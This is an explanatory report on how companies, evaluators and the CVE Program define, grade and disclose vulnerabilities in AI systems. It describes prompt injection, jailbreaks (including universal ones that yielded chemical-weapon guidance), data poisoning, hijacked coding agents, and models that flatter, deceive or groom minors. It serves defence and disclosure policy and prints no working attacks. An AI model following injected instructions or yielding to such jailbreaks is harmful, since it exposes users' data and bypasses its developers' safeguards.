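# Setting shared criteria for AI vulnerabilities and mitigation practices

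## What has to be agreed and who would agree it

A vulnerability in an AI system is, loosely, anything in it that could let harm happen. Examples include a bug in the server that runs a model, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and, on some definitions, a tendency to treat one group of people worse than another. Whoever receives a report of a vulnerability has to judge it. Software security has had shared systems for making these judgements since 1999. Companies, public bodies, researchers and volunteer groups have made many partial attempts to create them for AI, but according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard even for sorting weaknesses into categories.

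Two organisations can disagree on whether the same flaw is a vulnerability, how bad it is and who must act. In 2025 the security firm FireTail reported a weakness in Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that this was not a security bug because the attack could "only result in social engineering" (tricking a person), and that a fix would leave users just as easy to trick. The chatbots DeepSeek and Grok had the same weakness, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. This suggests that a defence was feasible, but it does not settle whether Google owed its users one.

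Ordinary software security uses four shared tools and practices to deal with flaws. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique identifier, so that a supplier and a hospital, for example, know they are discussing the same bug. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of weakness that give rise to vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a severity score from 0 to 10, but it "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency NIST. Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling the supplier about a flaw privately and allowing an agreed period to prepare a fix before publishing.

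People still dispute vulnerabilities under this system. One CVE record concerns cURL, a tool that programmers use to move data between computers. cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, responded, "A bug, sure. Security problem? No." Empirical Security's *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis* gives the argument that anyone able to trigger the bug can already run commands on the machine, so an attacker gains nothing. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) treat such disagreement as normal and provide a procedure for it. People who disagree about an ordinary bug therefore have a shared identifier, a definition to argue from and a process for raising the dispute.

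### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

"Flaw" is the broadest of the terms in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common report form, defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy may be explicit, like a company's published rules, or implicit, like the expectation that a translation tool will not insult its user. A flaw can exist for years without causing an incident, which is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

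Hazard and vulnerability are harder to tell apart. Longpre and colleagues define both, in almost the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers use the term "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability". In practice, safety engineers tend to imagine a system failing by itself and security professionals tend to imagine an adversary, but neither definition requires one.

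The CVE Program defines a vulnerability differently, as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether data and system are accurate and complete) or availability (whether authorised people can use the system). The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow a security policy, explicit or implicit, to be breached. This second part differs from the *FLARE-AI* definition of a flaw mainly in that the policy has to concern security. Much of the argument over AI is about this restriction. For example, an unfair hiring tool plainly breaches a policy, but few security teams would call that policy a security policy.

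Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* repeats a much narrower wording from an older CVE text, in which the weakness lies in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and mitigation "typically involves coding changes". At the wide end, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* includes incorrect predictions and degraded performance among the effects that can make a weakness a vulnerability.

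The term "incident" has the same problem. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, follows cybersecurity usage, in which an event counts as an incident even if it only potentially endangers a system, so two databases of "incidents" may cover different things. The labels can also overlap, as they do for a flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The security firm Varonis found that an attacker could use the flaw to extract a user's data, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the flaw has a CVE identifier, which makes it a vulnerability, but the OECD's entry on it, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), is in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

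### Why AI fits the arrangement badly

Anyone with the same version of a program can usually check for an ordinary bug. A machine-learning model, however, is expected to be wrong some of the time. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is worth very little, and even thousands of missed emails may call for nothing more than fresh training data. A report becomes valuable once it includes an easily repeated way past the filter. Yet some outputs are unacceptable even once, so somebody has to decide, case by case, when an error counts as a flaw.

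People also disagree about what the model should have done. Cattell and Ghosh point to the models that enforce Facebook's rules on hate speech, spam and harassment across many societies. An outsider can file a damning report about a decision that the company would defend as correct or as an understandable mistake. The company can also dismiss a sound report by saying that the system is operating within its normal error rate, which the outsider has no way to check.

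Models from rival companies can share a weakness even when they share no code, so often no single supplier can fix it for everyone. Bieringer and colleagues add that the cause may lie in the training data, in a model reused from another firm or in the surrounding code, and that it may be impossible to prove which. The severity of a weakness also depends on the product. In their example, an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green is far more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples.

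Repairs also need agreed criteria. A software patch changes particular lines of code, and the supplier can tell customers which version contains it. The remedy for a model may be to retrain it, alter its architecture or redefine its purpose. If the model runs as an online service, users may not see which version they have, and once the company has changed it, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem. Retraining may also fail to remove the weakness. The standard example is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or web page as though its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has a proper fix, but prompt injection will "remain a residual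 risk" that designers and operators have to manage, according to the post, as quoted by The Record.

These difficulties have already led bodies that normally work together to treat the same flaw differently. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, the coordination centre CERT issued a formal vulnerability note, but Cattell and Ghosh record that the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

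### Four decisions and three invented flaws

Anyone who writes common criteria has four decisions to make. Ordinary software security has a working answer to each.

| Decision | Question | Answer in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does this count as a flaw that we handle? | The CVE definition and rules |
| Type | What kind of flaw is it? | CWE |
| Severity | How serious is it, and for whom? | CVSS |
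| Response | Who must do what, by when, and whom must they tell? | Coordinated disclosure, then usually a patch |

AI companies tend to combine decisions about scope, severity and response. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, counted what AI vendors' vulnerability policies accept. The numbers are small, but 10 of 14 mentions of prompt injection put it in scope, compared with only 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Google's policy excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and partly because full mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason is about severity and the second is about response, but Google uses both to decide scope. A company that made these decisions separately could accept a jailbreak report as a genuine flaw, rate its severity low and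 admit that it has no complete fix. The finder would then have a record of the flaw, and other companies with the same weakness could learn of it.

Three invented examples help to test any proposed set of criteria.

Flaw A is a bug in model-serving software, the program that passes requests to a model and sends back the answers. The bug lets an outsider run commands on the server. Nearly everyone would call this a vulnerability. It is a coding error that a programmer can correct, and the presence of a model on the machine hardly affects the judgement.

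Flaw B is a jailbreak that gets a model to point out a software vulnerability. The developer's rules forbid the answer, so the safeguard has failed, but the attacker has learned nothing that an ordinary scanner would not have found. Whether B deserves an urgent response depends on whether one measures the failure of the safeguard or the help the attacker received.

In flaw C, a hiring assistant ranks equally qualified applicants lower when their names suggest one ethnic group. No attacker or break-in is involved. A single ranking can't prove the bias, which appears only when someone compares many applications that differ in little but the name. C is certainly a flaw under the broad definition, and the harm to the applicants ranked lower may be greater than any B could cause.

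Flaw B also contains two things that people easily confuse. The jailbreak is a flaw in an AI system, the kind of flaw this report covers. The vulnerability that the model pointed out is a flaw in somebody else's software, and that software's supplier can deal with it by the ordinary route, whether a person, a scanner or a model found it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reproduces a filing of 30 April 2026 in which a company warns investors about both in adjacent passages. One passage covers prompt injection and errors in AI agents, and the other covers AI that discovers security vulnerabilities faster than companies may be able to repair them. AI-found vulnerabilities matter to the criteria for AI flaws only because a jailbreak that unlocks the ability to find them is more serious when the model is better at it.

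### What each group wants from the criteria

Developers, the companies that build models, want to sort reports quickly and act on the problems they can fix. They told Longpre and colleagues that, besides the model's name, they need the version, the route of access (a website, a programming interface or another firm's product) and, because legal duties vary between countries, the location. They also have a commercial interest in a narrow definition of vulnerability, since a wide one means more bounties to pay and more faults to admit in public.

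Outside researchers, by contrast, want short forms, and worry that a long list of compulsory questions will stop people from reporting. They also need to know before they start what a company will accept, and many cannot find out. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no public channel for reports. Academic researchers also asked for separate ratings of harm to an individual and harm to society. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to any one of them but a lot across millions.

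Deployers, such as the employer that uses the hiring assistant in flaw C, build somebody else's model into their own service or workplace. They need to hear about flaws in what they run, but developers do not always tell them. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that attackers could hijack AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to steal passwords and keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid a bounty, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, and people on older versions had no warning.

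Developers and deployers each have reason to leave the repair to the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose consensus was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One anonymous participant called this "wrong-headed", arguing that the vulnerability lies in the whole system and that whoever deploys the model has to manage it. The objection is weak for flaw A, because whoever wrote the serving software can correct it. It is stronger for prompt injection, where the damage depends heavily on what the deployer has allowed the model to access.

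Security professionals want to handle AI flaws with the tools they already use, and the coordination bodies among them asked Longpre and colleagues for links to CVE and CWE. Risk professionals, who advise organisations on which risks to spend money on, need to know how likely a flaw is to cause harm in their own setting, which they cannot learn from a severity score alone. Bieringer and colleagues argue that nearly every model has potential weaknesses, so the useful information is which ones attackers exploit in practice.

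Governments tend to look first at the harm an incident causes. Bieringer and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring companies to report the impact of AI incidents, but not the security details behind them. Policy organisations want criteria that work across legal systems and feed into national reporting schemes. A security team can meet all of its profession's criteria and still leave out facts that a regulator needs, such as who was harmed and how badly.

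Affected communities, the people affected by an AI system whether or not they use it, need a definition that covers what happened to them and a way to get it corrected. Cattell and Ghosh observe that small harmed parties have little recourse unless lawyers or journalists take up their case. Company policies offer them little, since Piao and colleagues matched 320 public incidents to AI vendors and found that most concerned the safety of content, while vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities. The incident database they used relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it is skewed towards harms that somebody noticed. An applicant whom flaw C had pushed down the list would probably not appear in it, because she would have seen only a rejection.

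## Criteria that companies and outside evaluators write for themselves

In August 2023 Microsoft extended its "bug bar", the scale on which it rates vulnerabilities in its products, to AI. According to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the aim was to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing reports. But Microsoft alone wrote the framework and decides how it applies. Google does the same for its products. Transluce, a non-profit outside evaluator, has written its own rules for the flaws it finds in AI systems.

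### Microsoft's severity classification

The 2023 version added three categories. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's answer to a particular request without changing the model. Model manipulation covers tampering with a model or its data during training. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model's answers to infer confidential information, such as whether a certain record was in the training data. Ordinary bugs stayed under the older rules, even when they exposed a model. If a badly configured storage account lets someone copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), Microsoft treats the leak like any other.

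Because models make mistakes anyway, Microsoft set criteria for when a wrong output counts as a vulnerability. Someone must have clearly altered a valid input, the alteration must consistently produce the error, and the error must have a demonstrable effect on security. For example, if adding a faint pattern to banned images reliably gets them past a model that screens uploads, that is a vulnerability, whereas an occasional mislabeled photograph is only an error. Microsoft applied similar reasoning to injected instructions, which count if they make the model perform a completely different task but not if they only add irrelevant text to the prompt. For poisoned training data, someone has to show that the effect persists in the finished model, which is hard for an outsider who can't see how the company trained it.

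Severity depended on what the product did with the model's answer. If only the attacker saw the manipulated answer, Microsoft treated the report as out of scope. It rated the report higher if other users saw the answer or if the product used it to make decisions about them. The same weakness could therefore be out of scope in a private chat but serious in an assistant that reads other people's email.

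Microsoft has since made the ratings more exact. Prompt injection is now "Critical", the top rating, if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions in that user's name without the user doing anything. If the user must first click on something, the rating drops to "Important". For inferential disclosure, the rating depends on how confidential the leaked information is. Reconstructing confidential training records is "Important", for example, while reconstructing public ones is "Low". Microsoft also considers how easy the weakness is to exploit.

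Microsoft's 2023 criteria listed the extraction of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's maker gives the model, as a type of vulnerability, but the current version excludes it. Under Google's 2025 rules, it counted only when the extracted prompt contained sensitive information.

Microsoft's criteria now also cover harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm, help with chemical or biological weapons, and unequal treatment of demographic groups. Microsoft decides whether a report in one of these categories is in scope for investigation, but doesn't rate its severity. It considers how in-depth the model's answer was and whether the information was available elsewhere. It presents this approach as an early stage and invites reports on societal harm. For now, its engineers can rank security reports by severity but have no published way to rank harmful content reports,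 such as one about an unfair hiring tool and one about a chatbot that swears.

### Google's scope rules

Google's rules also depend on whether an attack has a victim other than the person typing. As of March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted prompt injections that victims could not see and that changed their accounts or assets. They also accepted injections into tools whose answers are used in decisions that directly affect victims. They excluded jailbreaks and false statements in the user's own session, which Google directed people to report through a separate channel. Rewards depended on an attack's probability and likely impact, with a maximum of $13,337.

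*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) adds a practical reason to the two given earlier for Google's exclusion of jailbreaks. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same because two prompts may share no words and still exploit one weakness. This makes it difficult to pay for jailbreaks, but it is a much weaker reason not to accept and record them.

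Brown and Jaycox also describe reports of bad behaviour that Google's staff could not reproduce, even with a clear video of it. A model may misbehave only about once in a hundred attempts, so the staff cannot know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or they should keep trying. Still, about one in six of the first 140 or so AI reports led a product team to act, a rate similar to that of Google's whole bounty programme.

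In October 2025 Google moved AI bug reports into a dedicated bounty programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that complaints about content belong in the product's own feedback tool because it records details that safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context. The programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

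Trade press reports disagree on whether Google's new AI bug bounty programme covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek lists them among the exclusions, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists them among the qualifying vulnerabilities. Each report is probably partly right, since Google had earlier accepted injections that harm a victim and excluded the manipulation of one's own session. Researchers would need to know which kinds qualify before spending weeks looking for them.

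### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues checked how common such rules are. They chose their 264 companies from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories to avoid firms that merely advertise AI. Gartner is a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and security contact files, and collected policies from the 168 companies that had a way to report flaws. They then extracted the passages about AI. To check consistency, two of the researchers separately classified a random sample of 100 of the 422 passages, and their agreement was strong (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

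Only 48 of the companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities at all. Those that did were far readier to accept some kinds than others.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

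Companies accept reports of flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property, but they often reject reports about what the model says. The pattern is fairly clear, though the numbers are small. The most common reasons for exclusion were that the finder had shown too little impact (eight cases), the model was behaving as expected (seven), and nobody could reproduce the problem consistently (five). Only two companies argued that a patch was impossible.

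Piao and colleagues classify 46 vendors as proactive because these companies state which AI flaws they want reported or where to report them. Another 115 have a policy that does not mention AI. The paper calls the remaining 103 "restrictive", though nearly all of them just have no reporting channel. Companies that pay for AI flaws generally do not pay less for them than for ordinary bugs. Of 33 programmes with public AI rewards, 20 use the same scale for both, nine pay more than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four pay less.

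The study, which runs to August 2025, measures what companies write in their policies, not how they respond to reports. A company with an excellent policy may ignore an emailed report of a flaw that a company with no policy might fix within a day.

### How Transluce classifies what it finds

An outside evaluator that knows about a flaw has to choose whom to tell first and when to publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, in force since August 2026, makes the choice depend on whether the flaw is a "security vulnerability" or a "behavioral flaw".

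Transluce uses "security vulnerability" more narrowly than the CVE Program does. The flaw must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
2. It could reasonably lead to concrete, near-term harm because malicious actors could exploit it and gain meaningful help from it.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability generally qualify as vulnerabilities. So does a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards, mainly those that let users get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of dangerous requests. Most other problems with a model's conduct count as behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors.

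When Transluce finds a security vulnerability, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both parties agree and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other companies whose systems probably share the weakness. For a behavioural flaw, it decides case by case whether to publish and whether to give the developer notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely stop people from choosing a safer product.

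Both procedures have exceptions. Transluce may hold back details that would mainly help attackers, and it may give no notice to a developer that retaliates against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy offering them legal protection. It may also sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for privileged access to a model. Such an agreement can override the 60-day limit, so the limit is least dependable for the models Transluce can examine most closely.

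The first condition excludes fewer cases than it seems to. Almost everyone would agree that a chatbot should not groom children, yet Transluce classes such grooming as behavioural. Presumably the other two conditions exclude it, either because the model can cause the harm without a malicious user or because no specific fix exists.

The third condition makes sense as a rule about timing, but it is the hardest to defend as part of a definition. A notice period gives the developer time to make a repair, and if no repair is possible, 60 days of silence may only leave users unknowingly exposed. But the condition means that a flaw could become a security vulnerability on the day someone invents a fix, though it was just as dangerous the day before. Prompt injection, which has no complete fix, might not qualify at all in its general form. A company that deploys an AI agent could still use advance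 warning of it, for example to cut off the agent's access to payroll records until the details are public.

Someone also has to judge whether a fix is feasible, and the developer usually knows the most about this and has the most to gain from saying that it isn't. Google considers that jailbreaks may be impossible to mitigate fully, while Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. Both positions are defensible, because a developer may be able to block one jailbreak without being able to prevent the next.

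Transluce's exceptions partly address the difficulty by allowing it to withhold dangerous details about systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It would be simpler to define a vulnerability by the first two conditions and consider whether it can be fixed only when deciding what to do about it. An unfixable flaw would then still count as a vulnerability, and its finder would still have to consider who needs a private warning.

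Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. According to Transluce, the standard's Requirement 5.4 is that evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in their independent evaluations. Evaluators with different criteria could apparently all comply, so the standard does not establish shared criteria.

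The independence of evaluators is also in dispute. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), argues that evaluators working inside AI companies should keep full editorial control, and that no frontier AI company should own them or tie their pay to their findings. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the Forum's rules are too weak. It says AEF-1's checks miss recent employment at an AI company and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope could also affect disclosure, because an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to call a flaw behavioural or agree to a longer delay. Bak-Coleman's objections concern incentives and do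 not show that any evaluator has misclassified a flaw.

### The three sample flaws

Suppose the three invented flaws, A, B and C, all turned up in a Microsoft product. The table shows how each set of rules would most likely apply to them.

| Flaw | Under Microsoft's criteria | Under Transluce's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A: bug that lets outsiders run commands on the server | Ordinary vulnerability, with a severity rating under the older rules | Security vulnerability; developer first, public generally within 60 days |
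| B: jailbreak that reveals what a scanner would find | Content issue, probably out of scope; no severity rating | Probably a behavioural flaw; notice and publication case by case |
| C: biased ranking of job applicants | Content issue under "Fairness", probably in scope; no severity rating | Behavioural flaw; notice and publication case by case |

Flaw A causes no trouble, because both organisations fall back on ordinary security practice.

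Flaw B fails under both for much the same reason. Microsoft's category for malicious uses covers answers that significantly reduce the effort or expertise needed for wrongdoing, particularly when the information is not widely available. Transluce requires that a flaw meaningfully help a malicious actor, and B does not. Google's 2025 rules came close to describing flaw B when they excluded harmful uses that other tools already allow, such as finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. Google (2023) used the same example when it first published its scope.

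This is reasonable as a judgement of the harm done, but it doesn't account for other requests the same jailbreak might work on. If the jailbreak worked on a wide range of dangerous requests, Transluce would treat it as universal and therefore as a security vulnerability. Finding out requires testing, and a developer that rejects the report as out of scope has little reason to do it.

Flaw C would be handled better now than a few years ago. Microsoft's "Fairness" category covers unequal treatment based on demographics, so a report would probably be in scope, but it would have no rating to show how urgent it was. Under Transluce's policy, C is behavioural because it involves no attacker, and there would be a good case for publishing quickly so that employers could choose another product. Applicants cannot choose the product, and neither set of rules includes a way to tell them what happened.

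### Who grades the reports

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who both find jailbreaks, complain that companies judge jailbreak reports in private. Developers often grade severity by unpublished rubrics that differ between companies, so a flaw that one company puts in its top class may hardly interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers and has contacts at most of the large ones. These developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute its severity ratings and set the timetable for repairs themselves.

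OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is necessary while a dangerous jailbreak still works. They object that it has no time limit and that researchers can't tell whether they may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

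Google's position on silence is better. It asks for time to fix a bug before publication, but, in Brown and Jaycox's words, "we buy bugs, not silence". However, it does not buy jailbreaks. A researcher with a jailbreak for weapons information could therefore report it to OpenAI or Anthropic and lose the right to discuss it, or keep that right and have no suitable place at Google to send it. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks does not require finders to agree to silence and lets them tell other affected companies, though it pays nothing.

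Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two motives for understating severity. One is reputation, since developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The other is liability. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later withdrew its support.

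These motives are plausible, but there is little evidence that companies act on them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of a lawsuit would explain the silence, but so would having too few staff to read reports. Without published rubrics or statistics, outsiders cannot tell whether a company underrates reports or honestly judges them less serious.

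Researchers who test a model for dangerous answers usually break the developer's terms of use, which exposes them to legal risk. They therefore look for a safe harbour, a promise that the company will not pursue people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the rest. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, offered comprehensive protection. Both findings can be true because a safe harbour may protect only the research that a policy invites, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

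In reply to the demand for a jailbreak programme, Google argues that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that its feedback tools suit this work better than a scheme that rewards single bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback tools, they received no acknowledgement after giving a response a thumbs-down and had no way to follow the complaint. They also found nowhere to describe the method behind a jailbreak, as opposed to the answer it produced.

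Google and the pair of Barton-Cooper and Gleave each have a point about repair. A company can block one class of jailbreaks quickly and still never run out of new classes to block. Research by one of the pair supports Google here, since it found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the stronger argument about reporting. The details that Google's tool records may help diagnose one bad answer, but someone who finds a reusable method that works on many questions needs a channel to explain it. A long repair also doesn't justify refusing the report, and Google already pays for reports of some prompt injections, which nobody knows how to eliminate either.

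### Appeals and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in, say, biosecurity to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. A shared scale for cyber jailbreaks is emerging, but it does not cover biological or chemical weapons. When a developer grades reports about its own models, they propose letting the person who found the jailbreak appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the published rubric. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the decision in published totals. If enough people appealed, these totals would show whether a developer habitually graded reports too low. The agreements that researchers sign would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but would let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, and describe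 their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period.

In the longer run they would take the grading away from developers and give it to a clearinghouse, an independent body through which all such reports would pass. It would work in four steps:

1. It takes reports all year round, after checking who the submitters are.
2. It grades each report by one rubric, written with input from all the frontier developers, and asks outside specialists to check the dangerous outputs.
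3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited period of secrecy for repairs.
4. It then helps the finder to publish, pays a bounty from the developers' money, and reports how common and how severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

The precedent for a clearinghouse is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, which has passed reports of software vulnerabilities between finders and suppliers since 1988. FLARE-AI, the common report form, can already route reports into CERT/CC's process. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) uses "clearinghouse" differently, to mean a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

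A clearinghouse would directly address the inconsistent grades and the question of who may warn whom. It would not be fully independent, because developers would pay the bounties and help write the rubric, and any of them could decline to take part. It would also store working jailbreaks for many models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves.

The volume of reports might be the more immediate problem. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme after a surge of invalid AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Those reports concerned ordinary software. Jailbreak reports take longer to check, since a reviewer may have to run the same prompt a hundred times and then ask a chemist whether the answer would work. Identity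 checks would discourage some invalid reports, but they would also deter finders who prefer to stay anonymous. The clearinghouse would also need many specialists before it could promise to grade reports quickly.

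## The CVE Program and AI flaws

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need rules that many organisations apply consistently and a procedure for settling disagreements about them. The CVE Program provides both for ordinary software. By the end of March 2026 it had 502 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign its identifiers, and its list held about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Since 2024 the people who run the programme have been trying to decide which AI flaws belong on the list.

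### Who runs the programme

The CVE Board sets the programme's direction, policies and rules. Its members come from security companies, universities, government agencies and users of vulnerability data, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2024). The membership list in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 January includes people from Microsoft, Cisco, GitHub, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It lists no affiliations with specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or with civil rights or consumer groups. Working groups draft proposals for the Board, which must give notice of any change to the rules and invite comments.

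Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products. Others are researchers, bounty companies or national response teams. Each CNA answers to a Root, which supervises a group of them. Top-Level Roots and a Council of Roots, which hears final appeals, sit above the Roots. A CNA of Last Resort can step in when no other CNA covers a product or the responsible one does not act. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme's Secretariat and is also a Top-Level Root and a CNA of Last Resort.

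CISA is the CVE Program's only sponsor. In June 2025, several Board members worried about the stability of the program's funding, and the Board discussed seeking money from other governments. A CISA official said in April 2026 that the funding was secure. Board members cannot easily check this, since the Secretariat has repeatedly told one of them that it cannot provide MITRE's contract with CISA.

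### From a report to a published record

A researcher's report of a bug in a commercial chatbot goes through four steps under the CVE Program's current rules, which have been in force since 25 August 2026.

1. The researcher contacts the CNA whose scope fits the product best. This is usually the supplier, which has a "right of first refusal" over the identifier.
2. The CNA decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it has reasonable evidence of one and expects the matter to become public, it should assign an identifier, even if nobody has a fix.
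3. If the CNA refuses, the next step depends on whether the bug is already public. If it is, a Root must decide after a refusal or 72 hours of silence. A Root that finds a vulnerability must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the bug is still private and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute.
4. The CNA publishes a record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the vulnerability and link to a public source.

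The supplier is therefore usually the first to judge its own product, though the rules partly offset this advantage. If a supplier admits a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no equivalent rule applies to denials. Since August 2026, a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without restrictive terms, or it loses its right of first refusal. An AI company that took requests only through a bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement would probably lose that right. If a supplier won't request an identifier or can't be reached, the finder can ask MITRE, which checks that the claim is unique and valid under the rules.

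Under the dispute policy of the CVE Program (2022), anyone who disagrees with a decision can dispute it by sending reasons and evidence to the CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. Either side can then appeal to the Root, the Top-Level Root and finally the Council of Roots, which may decline to hear the case. If the objection is valid but the CNA won't change the record, a CNA of Last Resort marks the record as disputed and adds the reasons. The Board put a revised policy to a vote in June 2025.

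The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which a supplier and another CNA, acting for a researcher, disagreed about whether a reported problem was a vulnerability. MITRE put the two in contact, and the CNA that had raised the dispute eventually published the record, resolving the disagreement in the researcher's favor.

Other disputes are never resolved. The CVE Program's older guidance, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, accepts that "one person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity". In October 2025, some Board members wanted a panel with several perspectives to make final decisions on disputed records, while others preferred to publish both positions and let users judge by their own circumstances. Publishing both would suit many AI flaws, because their severity depends so much on the product, but users who may have thousands of other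 records to read would have to judge each dispute themselves.

### The AI question before the Board

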